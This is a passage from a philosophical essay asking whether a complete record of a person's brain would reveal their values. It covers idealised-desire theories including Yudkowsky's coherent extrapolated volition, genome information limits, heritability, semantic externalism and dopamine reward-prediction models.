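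Richard Brandt (1979) started from a particular person's desires. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without praise or blame from anyone. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man who dreads dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the dread after repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite. Which desires he has and which of them fade are facts about his brain, but the theorist adds the information, the repetition and the rule that surviving desires count as rational. Brandt accepted that this rule also makes a foolish desire rational if it is too deeply ingrained to fade. To get from a person's good to what is right, he asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in.

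Peter Railton (1986) describes a traveller named Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton defined a person's good as what this informed advisor would want the actual person to want, not what he would want for himself, because the two may need different things. The informed Lonnie has no use for a medical handbook, for example, but would want the actual Lonnie to have one. The advisor combines concerns from Lonnie's own psychology with information and flawless reasoning from outside it. Railton's account of moral rightness adds a social standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal weight, which Lonnie's brain may not contain at all.

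David Lewis (1989) required less information but a particular attitude. In his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. By "valuing" he meant desiring to desire. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a man who, after a brain injury, no longer desires his wife but wishes he did. In Lewis's sense, he still values desiring her. The second-order desire and the disposition to keep or lose it are in the brain, but the vivid imagining is a condition the theory adds, and somebody has to decide who "we" are. Lewis saw that his theory implies different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different. He considered tying the definition to our actual dispositions, as Yudkowsky later tied "right" to *b*₀, but thought this made the worry harder to express without removing it. People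 who grew up after the drug could tie their word "right" to their own brains in the same way.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) extends idealisation to everybody at once and proposes it as the starting instruction for a very powerful machine. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He describes humanity's volition, in deliberately poetic terms, as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

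The conditions about knowledge and speed resemble Railton's. The condition that we be more like the people we wish we were can overturn a firm decision. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve is dangerous. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. He includes growing up together as a condition because people normally develop around others, and someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

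Even with a complete readout of Fred's brain, the machine would need what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, the procedure that turns the readout and other knowledge into a volition. The programmers have to define this procedure, and he points out that they could define it as one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. The readout would be just as accurate, but the result would have nothing to do with what Fred wants.

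### Can one advisor compare every life?

Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that nobody could have the knowledge these theories require. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) uses the example of first kisses. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, the advisor has to know what each would be like. But after experiencing several, the advisor can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. The same problem arises in comparing whole lives, because a person who has lived as a film star can't also know what village life is like for someone who has never wanted anything else.

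The advisor could live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel considered this too, but it isn't clear that it works, because the advisor would then remember all the lives at once, and each memory would affect how the others seemed. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that people need certain traits to appreciate certain lives. An advisor able to appreciate all of them might be so unlike the original person that its preferences had no authority over hers.

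A defender of idealisation can require the advisor to know less. Lonnie's advisor can compare milk with water without having lived as a monk. A modest amount of information would settle many choices, and where lives are too different to compare, there may be no fact about which is better for the person. This reply defends idealisation for ordinary decisions, but it is less useful for a machine that has to rank whole futures for humanity, since those options differ most from anything people have lived through. Sobel himself still considered informed desire the most plausible account of well-being in 2009, while granting that serious criticisms were unanswered.

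### Why improve anyone's desires?

Moore's point about natural descriptions of an act, known as the open question argument, applies to every definition of this kind. People can sensibly ask whether what they would want if fully informed is good, so "good" doesn't simply mean "what I would want if fully informed".

Brandt and Railton could accept this, because they were proposing a clearer concept to replace the ordinary one, not reporting what speakers mean. Yudkowsky argues in *The Meaning of Right* that the question only looks open. In his view, "right" and "the big function in your brain" refer to the same computation, but this isn't obvious because people cannot put that computation into words. He imagines a creature that knows no arithmetic but automatically perceives groups of objects by their remainder on division by five, so that seventeen objects look just like two. If told that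 this quality was a remainder, the creature could sensibly ask whether a group with that remainder really had the quality, and the answer would still be yes.

This shows how a correct definition could leave Moore's question feeling open, but not that any particular definition is correct. Someone who doubts that Firth's observer or the informed Lonnie settles what is right or good may have found a fault in the definition.

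Enoch, the moral realist who argues from deliberation, doubts that a theory that bases value on desire can justify such recipes. Enoch (2005), *Why idealize?*, uses the example of a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time, and a better watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to repair it. Likewise, improving people's desires makes sense if the improved desires track an independent truth about what is good. If desires make things good, it is unclear why we should improve them instead of using the desires people actually have.

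One answer is that idealised desires give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks a theory needs some other support, since anyone can adjust a definition until it fits. Lewis's answer is that people already trust their desires more when they have imagined the options fully. Enoch replies that ordinary people do this because they think they are discovering values that already exist. He concedes that his argument leaves room for a revisionary theory, on which ordinary thought is mistaken about values and should be replaced. Sobel notes that several of the best-known idealising theories are revisionary.

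Sobel's own answer is that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is different from the one she would get. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will have them rinse their mouth between flavours, and may vary the order in case toothpaste spoils the first taste. The tester does not need a view about which flavour should win. The independent facts the test reveals are non-moral facts about how each flavour tastes.

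This is a good reason to require accurate information, and it defeats Enoch's claim that a theory based on desire has no reason to idealise at all. But it does not justify the theories' other conditions. Someone who knew exactly what his options were like would not thereby be impartial, as Firth's observer is. Accurate information also doesn't explain why Fred's wish to be free of hatred should outrank the hatred. Sobel restricts his argument to well-being, where impartiality doesn't come up. A theory of what is *right* needs some of these other conditions, and Enoch's challenge to them still seems to stand.

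### When the order of learning matters

Even if all the conditions are settled, there may be no single answer to what a person would want after learning everything, because the order in which they learn things may affect what they end up wanting.

Take Ines, who has no firm view about eating pork. Let *c* be how strongly she wants farm animals spared, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let her start at 0.5. If *c* ends above 0.5 she gives up pork, and if it ends below 0.5 she goes on eating it. She has two things to learn:

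- what a pig goes through at slaughter, which raises *c* by 0.3, unless *c* is already below 0.5, when it leaves her cold
- what pig farming means to her grandparents' village, which lowers *c* by 0.3, unless *c* is already above 0.5, when it seems beside the point

If she learns about slaughter first, *c* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, learning about the village then makes no difference, and she gives up pork. If she learns about the village first, *c* falls to 0.2, learning about slaughter then makes no difference, and she keeps eating pork. She ends up with the same true beliefs in both cases and makes no error of logic. A scan of her brain at the start could in principle be used to predict both results, but not to determine which of them is her idealised preference.

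Order has this effect only because Ines's new wants change how the next fact affects her. If each fact always moved her by 0.3, she would return to 0.5 in either order. One could require her to keep an open mind, or to take in both facts at once as Firth's observer does. But her brain has no settled way to absorb everything at once, so the theorist would have to invent one. The numbers are made up, and how often real people's values depend on order this way is an empirical question.

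In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky accepts that different orders might lead a person to "distinct attractors", stable end points that the person would not leave. He tentatively suggests running through all the orders and seeing how far the results agree. For Ines, the results split evenly. With 20 facts there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders, so a machine could only sample them. It would also need a rule for what to put in the sequences, and one commenter asks whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument.

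Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability in a person's volition "spread". He also uses "muddle" for self-contradiction and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. If spread and muddle are too great, the machine should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. That is sensible engineering, but it doesn't answer the moral question.

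### Whether idealised people would agree

People start with different brains, so their idealised values may also differ. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* gives an example of how values might converge. One man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah. If neither being exists and both men learn this, their desires may move closer together. The example works because the disagreement rests on a factual belief, but two people who agreed on every fact might still differ about how much liberty to give up for safety. The chapter lists how much values would converge among its open questions.

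In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky bases his optimism on the similarity of human brains. Any human who hears about the three people and their pie will think of giving each a third. He expects disagreements between people to shrink further if both sides know all the facts and have a million years to think, though he allows that they might not. A psychopath who insists on the whole pie may never be persuaded, and then the dispute can only be settled through politics. Clippy would not respond to moral argument at all.

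The theories treat lasting disagreement differently. On Firth's definition, an act is not right if even one ideal observer withholds approval. Lewis's theory allows something to be a value for one population and not for another. If "right" refers to a separate function in each speaker, two people who still disagree about liberty after full reflection are not contradicting each other, just as Street's two groups with different meanings for "good" were not. Many people will find that hard to believe, because such disputes look like the clearest moral disagreements.

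*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* weighs people's wishes instead of just counting them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not filling their lives with it. Soon after writing these rules, he doubted whether to build them in from the start, since they might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first solution. No fact about any one brain determines how much a minority's strong preference should count against a majority's weak one.

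### Who chooses the idealisation?

A construct from brains is still a more plausible standard of what is right than a raw brain state, because people don't treat their present wants as final. Fred will be sorry if he gets box A. Former defenders of slavery came to think they had been wrong, not just that their tastes had changed. If the standard were whatever people favoured at the time, they could not have been wrong. Nearly all the information needed to work out the construct could still be in brains, including how each person would respond to facts and arguments they haven't encountered.

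The drawback is that someone has to specify the construct by choosing a starting date, a set of people, the changes that count as learning, an order or a way of combining orders, and a rule for handling disagreement. Yudkowsky tries to hand these choices back to the people concerned. His formula ends "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", so that Fred's own views about how to idealise Fred help to decide the procedure.

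But Fred's present views about idealisation may be as ill-informed as his choice of box, and consulting an improved Fred requires a method of improving him. Yudkowsky acknowledges this circularity in a reply to another commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He says that a volition cannot be defined as whatever that volition says it should be, because such a definition "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything". Someone therefore has to write a first version without consulting the volition, and he calls the choice a guess that others can challenge on moral grounds. Nobody has shown whether different first versions would lead to the same end point. A scan could reveal that Fred wants box A because he believes the diamond is in it, and that he would change his mind if he looked inside. But whoever writes the procedure still has to decide whether to go by what Fred would want after looking.

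## Is a brain enough, or is part of the information in genes, bodies and society?

To work out what Fred would want after looking in the box, a procedure needs Fred's brain as an input. It may also need his genes, his body, the customs of his society or the world around him, since all of these help to explain why he wants a diamond in the first place. What matters to an investigator is how much they would lose by reading only the brain. In Shannon's notation, let *V* be what Fred values, *B* his brain and *L* some other location. The information that *L* adds for someone who already has *B* is

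I(V;L|B) = H(V|B) − H(V|B,L)

If the result is zero, an investigator who has the brain does not need *L*. *L* may still have caused Fred's values, just as the metalworkers caused the mass of the kilogram.

### What fits in a genome

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities at each position, so each can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the whole genome can carry at most

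3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes.

*Lost in translation* gives nearly the same bound and compares it to the capacity of a compact disc. The usable amount is probably much smaller, because it is implausible that every position in the genome matters to the brain, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

The same article estimates that the brain stores about 10¹⁴ bits, on the very conservative assumption that each synapse, or connection between neurons, stores one bit. *The Mind-Brain Relationship as a Mathematical Problem* gives a higher estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the bits per synapse from rat brain tissue. They compared the sizes of pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had made on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in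 a pair had the same history of activity, so the closeness of their sizes showed how finely a synapse can be adjusted. They estimated about 4.7 bits per synapse. The estimates for a human brain therefore range from 12.5 terabytes (10¹⁴ synapses at one bit each), about 16,000 times what the genome can hold, to nearly 590 terabytes (10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each), about 760,000 times what the genome can hold.

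The genome of the nematode *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302², or about 91,000, entries. Its genome can hold up to 200 million bits. The human genome is too small for such a list, so it has to contain rules for wiring. A rule such as "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size.

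A short set of rules can specify much of what a network can do. Shuvaev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits, and a second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, to generate those strengths. A digit network with the generated strengths got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. The generated strengths gave it no head start in learning to sort pictures of clothing. The experiment is not a realistic model of brain development, but there is similar evidence from animals. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes deer mice that grew up with foster mothers of another species and still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

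One might think that the small genome proves the brain to be simple. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity* argues that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that built it, so the brain's wiring must be hugely redundant. The principle is sound. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces something, then, apart from a small constant,

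K(adult brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + K(chance events in development)

But the second term can be very large. Someone who remembers the plots of a thousand novels did not get them from a genome.

The bound therefore rules out a genome that contains the whole brain, but not one that contains everything its owner ultimately values, which might take much less information. In a comment on Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety, roughly guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inherited reward circuitry and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. He likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani. Genes may help explain why he enjoys sweet things and pretty views, but no gene refers to Dani in particular. Similarly, identical twins have almost the same DNA,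 yet each may love a different husband for his own sake.

### Why genes cannot point at a learned concept

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner says he thinks genes face an obstacle to encoding values that is unrelated to their size. He asks the reader to imagine engineers who want a machine to value trees. The machine will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows yet which circuits will hold it. The engineers therefore can't write code in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees the machine believes exist.

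The fear of death poses a similar problem. Children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from one child to the next, so a genetic program could not pick out the right ones to wire to fear. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner or of someone's higher status. The senses are an exception, because the cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places. Genes could specify a circuit that takes those signals, detects cute faces and triggers reward. Turner thinks people learn most of their values with the help of fairly simple circuits like this.

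Turner doubts that genes specify a circuit that finds the concept of a person by looking in roughly the same place relative to the visual areas in everyone. He argues that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so the circuit would miss its target in them and they would lack whatever concern for others it was supposed to produce. He allows that evolution might have found some other method. He first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of mental event at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation and later lowered it to 3%.

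Commenters on his essay suggest two other methods. One is a crude inherited detector that guides learning briefly and then gives way to what the animal has learned. Goslings, for example, follow the first large moving thing they see after hatching, normally their mother, but Konrad Lorenz got them to follow him. The other method uses bodily systems that regulated food, temperature and reproduction long before complex brains existed. A commenter argues that evolution connected the new learning machinery to these systems through internal sensations such as hunger. Genes then only have to make hunger unpleasant, and the brain learns for itself what food is. Turner found this plausible but did not see how it would make love of family easier to specify.

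If either suggestion is right, genes have more influence over learned values than Turner's title implies, though much depends on what counts as specifying a value "directly". The suggestions matter less to the question of where the information is. A gosling's genes help cause its attachment, but they do not record which goose it is attached to. An investigator could learn that only from the gosling's brain and surroundings.

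### What heritability measures

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote his essay against shard theory, an account by Turner and Quintin Pope on which people learn their values with the help of simple inherited reward circuits. He thinks it makes the mind too much of a blank slate. His evidence is that many values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with differences in their genes:

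h² = variance due to genes / total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability (*h*²) from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that scores on a test of political values correlate at 0.45 between identical twins and at 0.25 between fraternal twins (the numbers are invented). If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings and the effects of genes simply add up, the gap of 0.20 reflects half of the genetic effect, so *h*² is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. The remaining 0.05 of the correlation between identical twins comes from growing up in the same home.

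Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He also cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 49% and the shared home typically had a negligible effect. Moral and religious attitudes are also heritable to some degree. Heritability rises with age for many traits, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if genes only supplied a starting point for experience to build on.

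Byrnes has a good explanation for the rise. He imagines Alice, whose inherited reward system would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but who never hears any as a child. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more, finds these ideas and adopts them. Her genes therefore have more effect on her political views at 40 than at 10, though they contain no information about politics. Pope did not dispute Miller's figures. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variance in a typical trait, including values, and said his theory was about how they do so.

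Miller's other objection is that genes build spines and retinas without "scanning" the finished organ, so they shouldn't be required to locate a finished concept. But the concept of death, unlike a spine, depends on what a person learns. His better point comes from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that genes can leave out any information the environment reliably supplies. Children will always encounter falling objects, so their genes need not describe gravity. A value that nearly everybody develops could likewise depend on genes and on regular features of childhood, without being written out in either.

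Heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, not where the content of a value is stored. Nearly everyone has two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is low because most of the differences come from accidents and disease. Similarly, if almost all parents want their children to live, twin studies will reveal hardly anything about the source of that wish, because there is little variation to explain. One commenter adds that a heritability figure applies only to the time and place of the people studied.

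Miller expects scientists to predict a person's values from their genome by adding up the small effects of thousands of variants. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* argues that researchers have greatly overstated the benefits of such scores and that the scores can obscure cultural influences. Even a good prediction would be only indirect evidence of a person's values, like a year of shop receipts. Miller asks what a machine should conclude if someone's stated values differ from the genetic forecast. The person may have outgrown their inherited tendencies, or propaganda may have changed what they would otherwise have wanted. The genome can't show which happened, because the forecast would be equally wrong in both cases.

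Genes hold some information that a scan of the brain's connections would miss. Sexual desire increases at puberty through development and not only through learning, so a wiring diagram of a ten-year-old's brain wouldn't show everything the child will want at twenty. This matters for theories that ask what a person would come to value. But neurons carry the genome in their nuclei, so a sufficiently complete record of the brain would include it.

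### Inherited drives and what culture adds

George Pugh, who worked on automated planning systems, suggested in *Human Values, Free Will, and the Conscious Mind* (1976) how a few inherited values could give rise to many learned ones. He described the brain as a "value-driven decision system". Such a system takes in data, updates a model of its situation, searches through possible decisions, predicts the consequences of each and assigns them a value. Its designer must supply the primary values, which are the system's ultimate criteria, but the system can then develop secondary values as practical aids. A chess program, for example, may have winning as its only primary value but learn to protect its queen.

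Pugh thinks evolution built primary values into humans, and he calls these values "the ultimate source of all human values". People feel them as the unpleasantness of pain and hunger or the pleasure of food and sex, and neither argument nor social pressure can change them. Moral and social principles are secondary values, which people develop from experience of the world and of their own primary values.

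Inherited drives may cause people's other values without being the only things people want for their own sake. A boy may first tell the truth to avoid punishment, then grow into a man who would tell it even when it would hurt him badly and nobody could catch him lying. His honesty is still secondary in Pugh's terms, but it has become a terminal value. His brain contains both the drives and the honesty, so an investigator who recorded only the inherited drives would miss the honesty.

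*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) gives a second version of this division. The first part is the reward systems that all mammals share, which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp classified as play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. The second is the reward systems with specifically human elaborations, such as those behind storytelling and gift giving. The third is what people have produced by thinking about their values over thousands of years.

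Sarma and Hay want to give a value-learning machine a better starting guess, so that it needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They imagine a machine with mammalian goals that studies all of human literature and film, and they expect its values to gradually take on the finer detail of human society. That seems optimistic. Knowing that humans share a care system with rats might help a machine understand why people look after infants. But the machine couldn't learn from this how much people should give to strangers, which humans with all seven systems still disagree about after reading the same books.

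Culture gives more reason than genes do to doubt that one brain is enough. Sarma and Hay note that a child can learn a society's customs about preparing food without living through the history that produced them. In such cases we don't need the history, because what it produced is now in the child's brain. But people also want things whose details they have never learned. A woman may want to be buried according to the rites of her religion without knowing what they are. Her brain contains the wish and the willingness to defer to a priest, but the rites are in the priest's memory and in books, so someone who read only her brain could not carry out her wish.

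### Does the liver want anything?

Bodies regulate themselves in thousands of ways that people are unaware of. In *EA's brain-over-body bias* (2022), Miller criticises effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, for overlooking the values he sees in this regulation. He argues that if a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a house within a temperature range without being conscious, then the mechanisms that keep blood sugar and body temperature within limits have goals too, and one can infer a body's "revealed preferences" from what it does. He adds that the brain makes up only about 2% of body weight, and that the gut has a nervous system of 200 to 600 million neurons that can learn.

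Miller's best examples are cases where what a person wants conflicts with what keeps their body alive. A girl with anorexia says she is overweight and shouldn't eat, while her failing heart rhythm indicates she may soon die. A student wants to kill himself, though his other organs are working to keep him alive. In both cases, most people would want a machine to protect the body. But Miller also describes a patient in severe pain from a terminal disease who wants to die, even though the patient's body is still working to stay alive. He thinks the machine might rightly follow that patient's wish.

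If the body had values that counted for themselves, it is hard to see why they should be overridden in the last case, where the heart is beating just as hard. A simpler explanation is that people are thinking about the person each time. The girl and the student would probably be glad later that someone had stopped them, and the dying patient would not. The thermostat argument would also apply to tumours. Miller says that cancer cells develop "selfish" agendas, and a tumour recruits blood vessels and resists treatment as if it were pursuing a goal, but nobody concludes that its preferences deserve weight. A commenter on the essay argues that the body matters because a person's experience depends on it, which would explain why a tumour's success benefits no one.

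Miller could reply that newborn babies and people in comas have interests even though they can't form preferences. A theory that health is good for people whether or not they want it would support him. But on that theory, facts about the body help determine what is good for a person, which doesn't require the liver to value anything.

A machine would still need to know a lot about bodies to serve the values that brains contain. Miller imagines a jujitsu student who tells a robot partner to attack as hard as it can. The robot has to know how much pressure will break her elbow, which she could not tell it. Her wish to avoid a broken elbow is in her brain, and the robot needs to know the breaking point to respect that wish. Bodies may also have shaped the values themselves. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any fully general intelligence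 will need a body and will therefore come to share human concerns with coordination, social life and common resources. Even if he is right, his argument is about how minds acquire values, not where an investigator would find them.

### Same brain, different wishes

Semantic externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) supports it with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man named Oscar lived on Earth and his exact double lived on Twin Earth, if we ignore the different liquids in their bodies, as Putnam's readers usually do. When Oscar said "water", he was talking about H₂O, and his double was talking about XYZ.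 Since their brains matched, the difference in what they meant came from something outside their brains.

Putnam wrote about the meanings of words, and later philosophers extended the argument to beliefs and desires. If Oscar wanted water, only H₂O would satisfy his desire, and only XYZ would satisfy his double's. The difference seems minor for a thirsty man, who mainly wants to stop being thirsty and could drink either liquid, but it matters far more for things people value for their own sake. The mother who would die pushing her son out of the path of a truck has a double on Twin Earth, whose brain is in the same state but who loves a different boy. If someone secretly exchanged the boys, neither mother would notice, but each would have lost the boy she loved.

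Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) makes the case with social facts instead of chemical ones. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the man with the same physical history in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There, his statement to the doctor is true, and he is thinking about a different kind of disease. If he also left his savings to "arthritis research", the two communities should spend the money differently, even though his brain is physically the same in both.

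Some philosophers dispute what these stories are supposed to show. Tim Crane argued in 1991 that the doubles share all their concepts. On this view, Oscar's word "water" could apply to both liquids, and Burge's patient has the same concept in both communities but is wrong in one of them about what the word means. This is more plausible for water than for the two sons, because each mother seems to love a particular boy rather than any boy who fits a description.

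Other internalists accept the stories but say that the doubles also share a kind of content that depends only on what is in their heads, which they call narrow content. It explains why both men walk to the well. Jerry Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), treated narrow content as a function from surroundings to what a thought is about. If *N* is the narrow content of "water", then

N(Earth) = H₂O

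N(Twin Earth) = XYZ

*N* is the same for Oscar and his double, and a scan might in principle reveal it. Critics object that *N* is hard to specify. The description "the drinkable liquid in our rivers" fails because "river" also refers to things outside the head. An internalist can answer that "river" has a narrow content too, but then someone has to work out the functions for all of a person's concepts together.

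Whichever side is right about what deserves the name "desire", the function needs an input. Someone who knew *N* but not which planet Oscar lived on could not tell which liquid to give him. This leaves a gap in Yudkowsky's fixed function R(*a*, *b*₀), which judges an act by a brain state at a chosen time. If externalists are right, or if Fodor's version of internalism is, the function also has to take the surroundings at that time:

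R₀(*a*) = R(*a*, *b*₀, *w*₀)

Here *w*₀ includes the boy the mother raised and the community whose doctors the patient defers to. Otherwise swapping the boys would change whom the mother's values were about, just as, on the simple theory, the drug in the water supply changed what was right.

### How much a brain leaves out

A sufficiently complete record of the brain would include the genome, and the body's regulation does not seem to be a set of values. Both mainly explain how brains came to have their values, or how to satisfy them. But a person's surroundings help determine which boy a mother loves, and society holds the details of whatever people want but leave others to define. Both therefore add information about values that is missing from the person's brain, so I(V;L|B) is greater than zero. Scanning everyone's brain would recover much of what one person leaves to others, such as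 the burial rites that the priest remembers, but the scans would not replace the boy himself in determining whom the mother loves.

An investigator who lives in the same world as the person can easily get most of this missing information, for example by asking the priest or seeing which boy comes home from school. The gap becomes serious if investigators have the scan but no access to the person's surroundings. Visitors from Twin Earth who found a perfect record of Oscar's brain, and knew nothing about Earth, would conclude that he wanted XYZ.

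## Which features of a brain would count as a person's values?

An investigator with a complete record of someone's brain would still have to decide which features of it count as the person's values. Neuroscientists have found signals that track reward, craving, pleasure and choice, and some researchers think values are concepts people learn over a lifetime. The decision matters because these candidates often lead to different conclusions about what a person values.

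Take Marta, who has smoked since she was sixteen and wants to quit. She craves a cigarette about once an hour, though she enjoys only the first one of the day. Her father died of lung cancer, and she worries that her young daughter will lose her the same way. Last month she paid £200 for a course to help her stop. This afternoon a colleague held out an open packet, and she took one.

### Dopamine and surprise

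Dopamine neurons in the midbrain are an obvious place to look for a person's values because they respond to rewards. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effects. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways linked to these neurons, and often choose this over food and sex.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained what single dopamine neurons did while monkeys learned a simple task. When a small light came on, the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

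The explanation is that the neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Let *V*(*t*) be the animal's forecast, at moment *t*, of the reward still to come in the trial. Let *r*(*t*) be the reward that arrives at that moment, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

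The model keeps a separate weight *w*ᵢ for each moment after the light, and the forecast at that moment is simply the weight. After each trial the weights change by

Δ*w*ᵢ = α Σₜ *x*ᵢ(*t*) δ(*t*)

where α is the learning rate and *x*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 when exactly *i* moments have passed since the light, and 0 otherwise. Each forecast therefore moves by α times the error at its own moment.

Suppose that juice worth 1 arrives at the second moment after the light, that γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and that all forecasts start at 0. On the first trial the error at the second moment is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so *V*(2) rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error there is only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the error at the first moment is now 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the signal has begun to move back towards the light. After many trials both forecasts are close to 1, and the errors match the pattern in the monkeys: the juice causes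 no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0), the unpredictable light causes an error of 1 because the forecast jumps from 0 to 1, and missing juice causes an error of −1.

If Marta's neurons work the same way, her colleague's unexpected offer caused a large burst, while her usual morning cigarette causes hardly any. An investigator who used the signal to measure value would conclude that she stopped valuing the cigarette once it became routine. Her daughter comes home safely from school every day, as Marta expects, so the error is zero then too. The signal also carries little information about what the reward was, since the monkeys' neurons responded the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice.

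The prediction error is a teaching signal, so the other two quantities in the equation are better candidates for a person's values. But *V* is a forecast, and it depends on accidents of learning. Schultz and colleagues describe a rat that has learned that a light predicts food. If a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food. A rat that had first learned that the sound predicts food would presumably have learned nothing about the light.

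That leaves *r*, whatever the brain treats as rewarding in itself. Nicotine acts directly on the dopamine system, so by this measure Marta values nicotine, and would even if someone had been slipping it into her coffee. This measure also implies that a drug dealer gives people more of what they ultimately value, and many addicts would disagree with that.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking, which people usually treat as the same thing. Wanting is the pull towards something, as in appetite or craving, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Rats show liking in their faces, for example by licking their lips at a sweet taste. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas make no effort to eat and will starve beside their food, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths.

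Sotala describes another experiment, by Tindell and colleagues, on rats, which normally neither want nor like very salty water. When the rats become short of salt, they start to do both, but they want the salt before they have tasted it in their new condition and could learn that they now like it. A learner that relied only on the update rule above would have kept its low forecast for salt until the next taste. The rats seem to have worked out what to want from the current state of their bodies.

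Marta wants a cigarette every hour but likes only the first of the day, so whether she values the later ones depends on whether we measure values by wanting or by liking. Liking would also count other pleasures, such as breakfast with her daughter. Sotala suggests a machine that learns human values should look mainly at liking, because things people want without liking may be closer to compulsions. He calls this a preliminary conjecture that needs more investigation.

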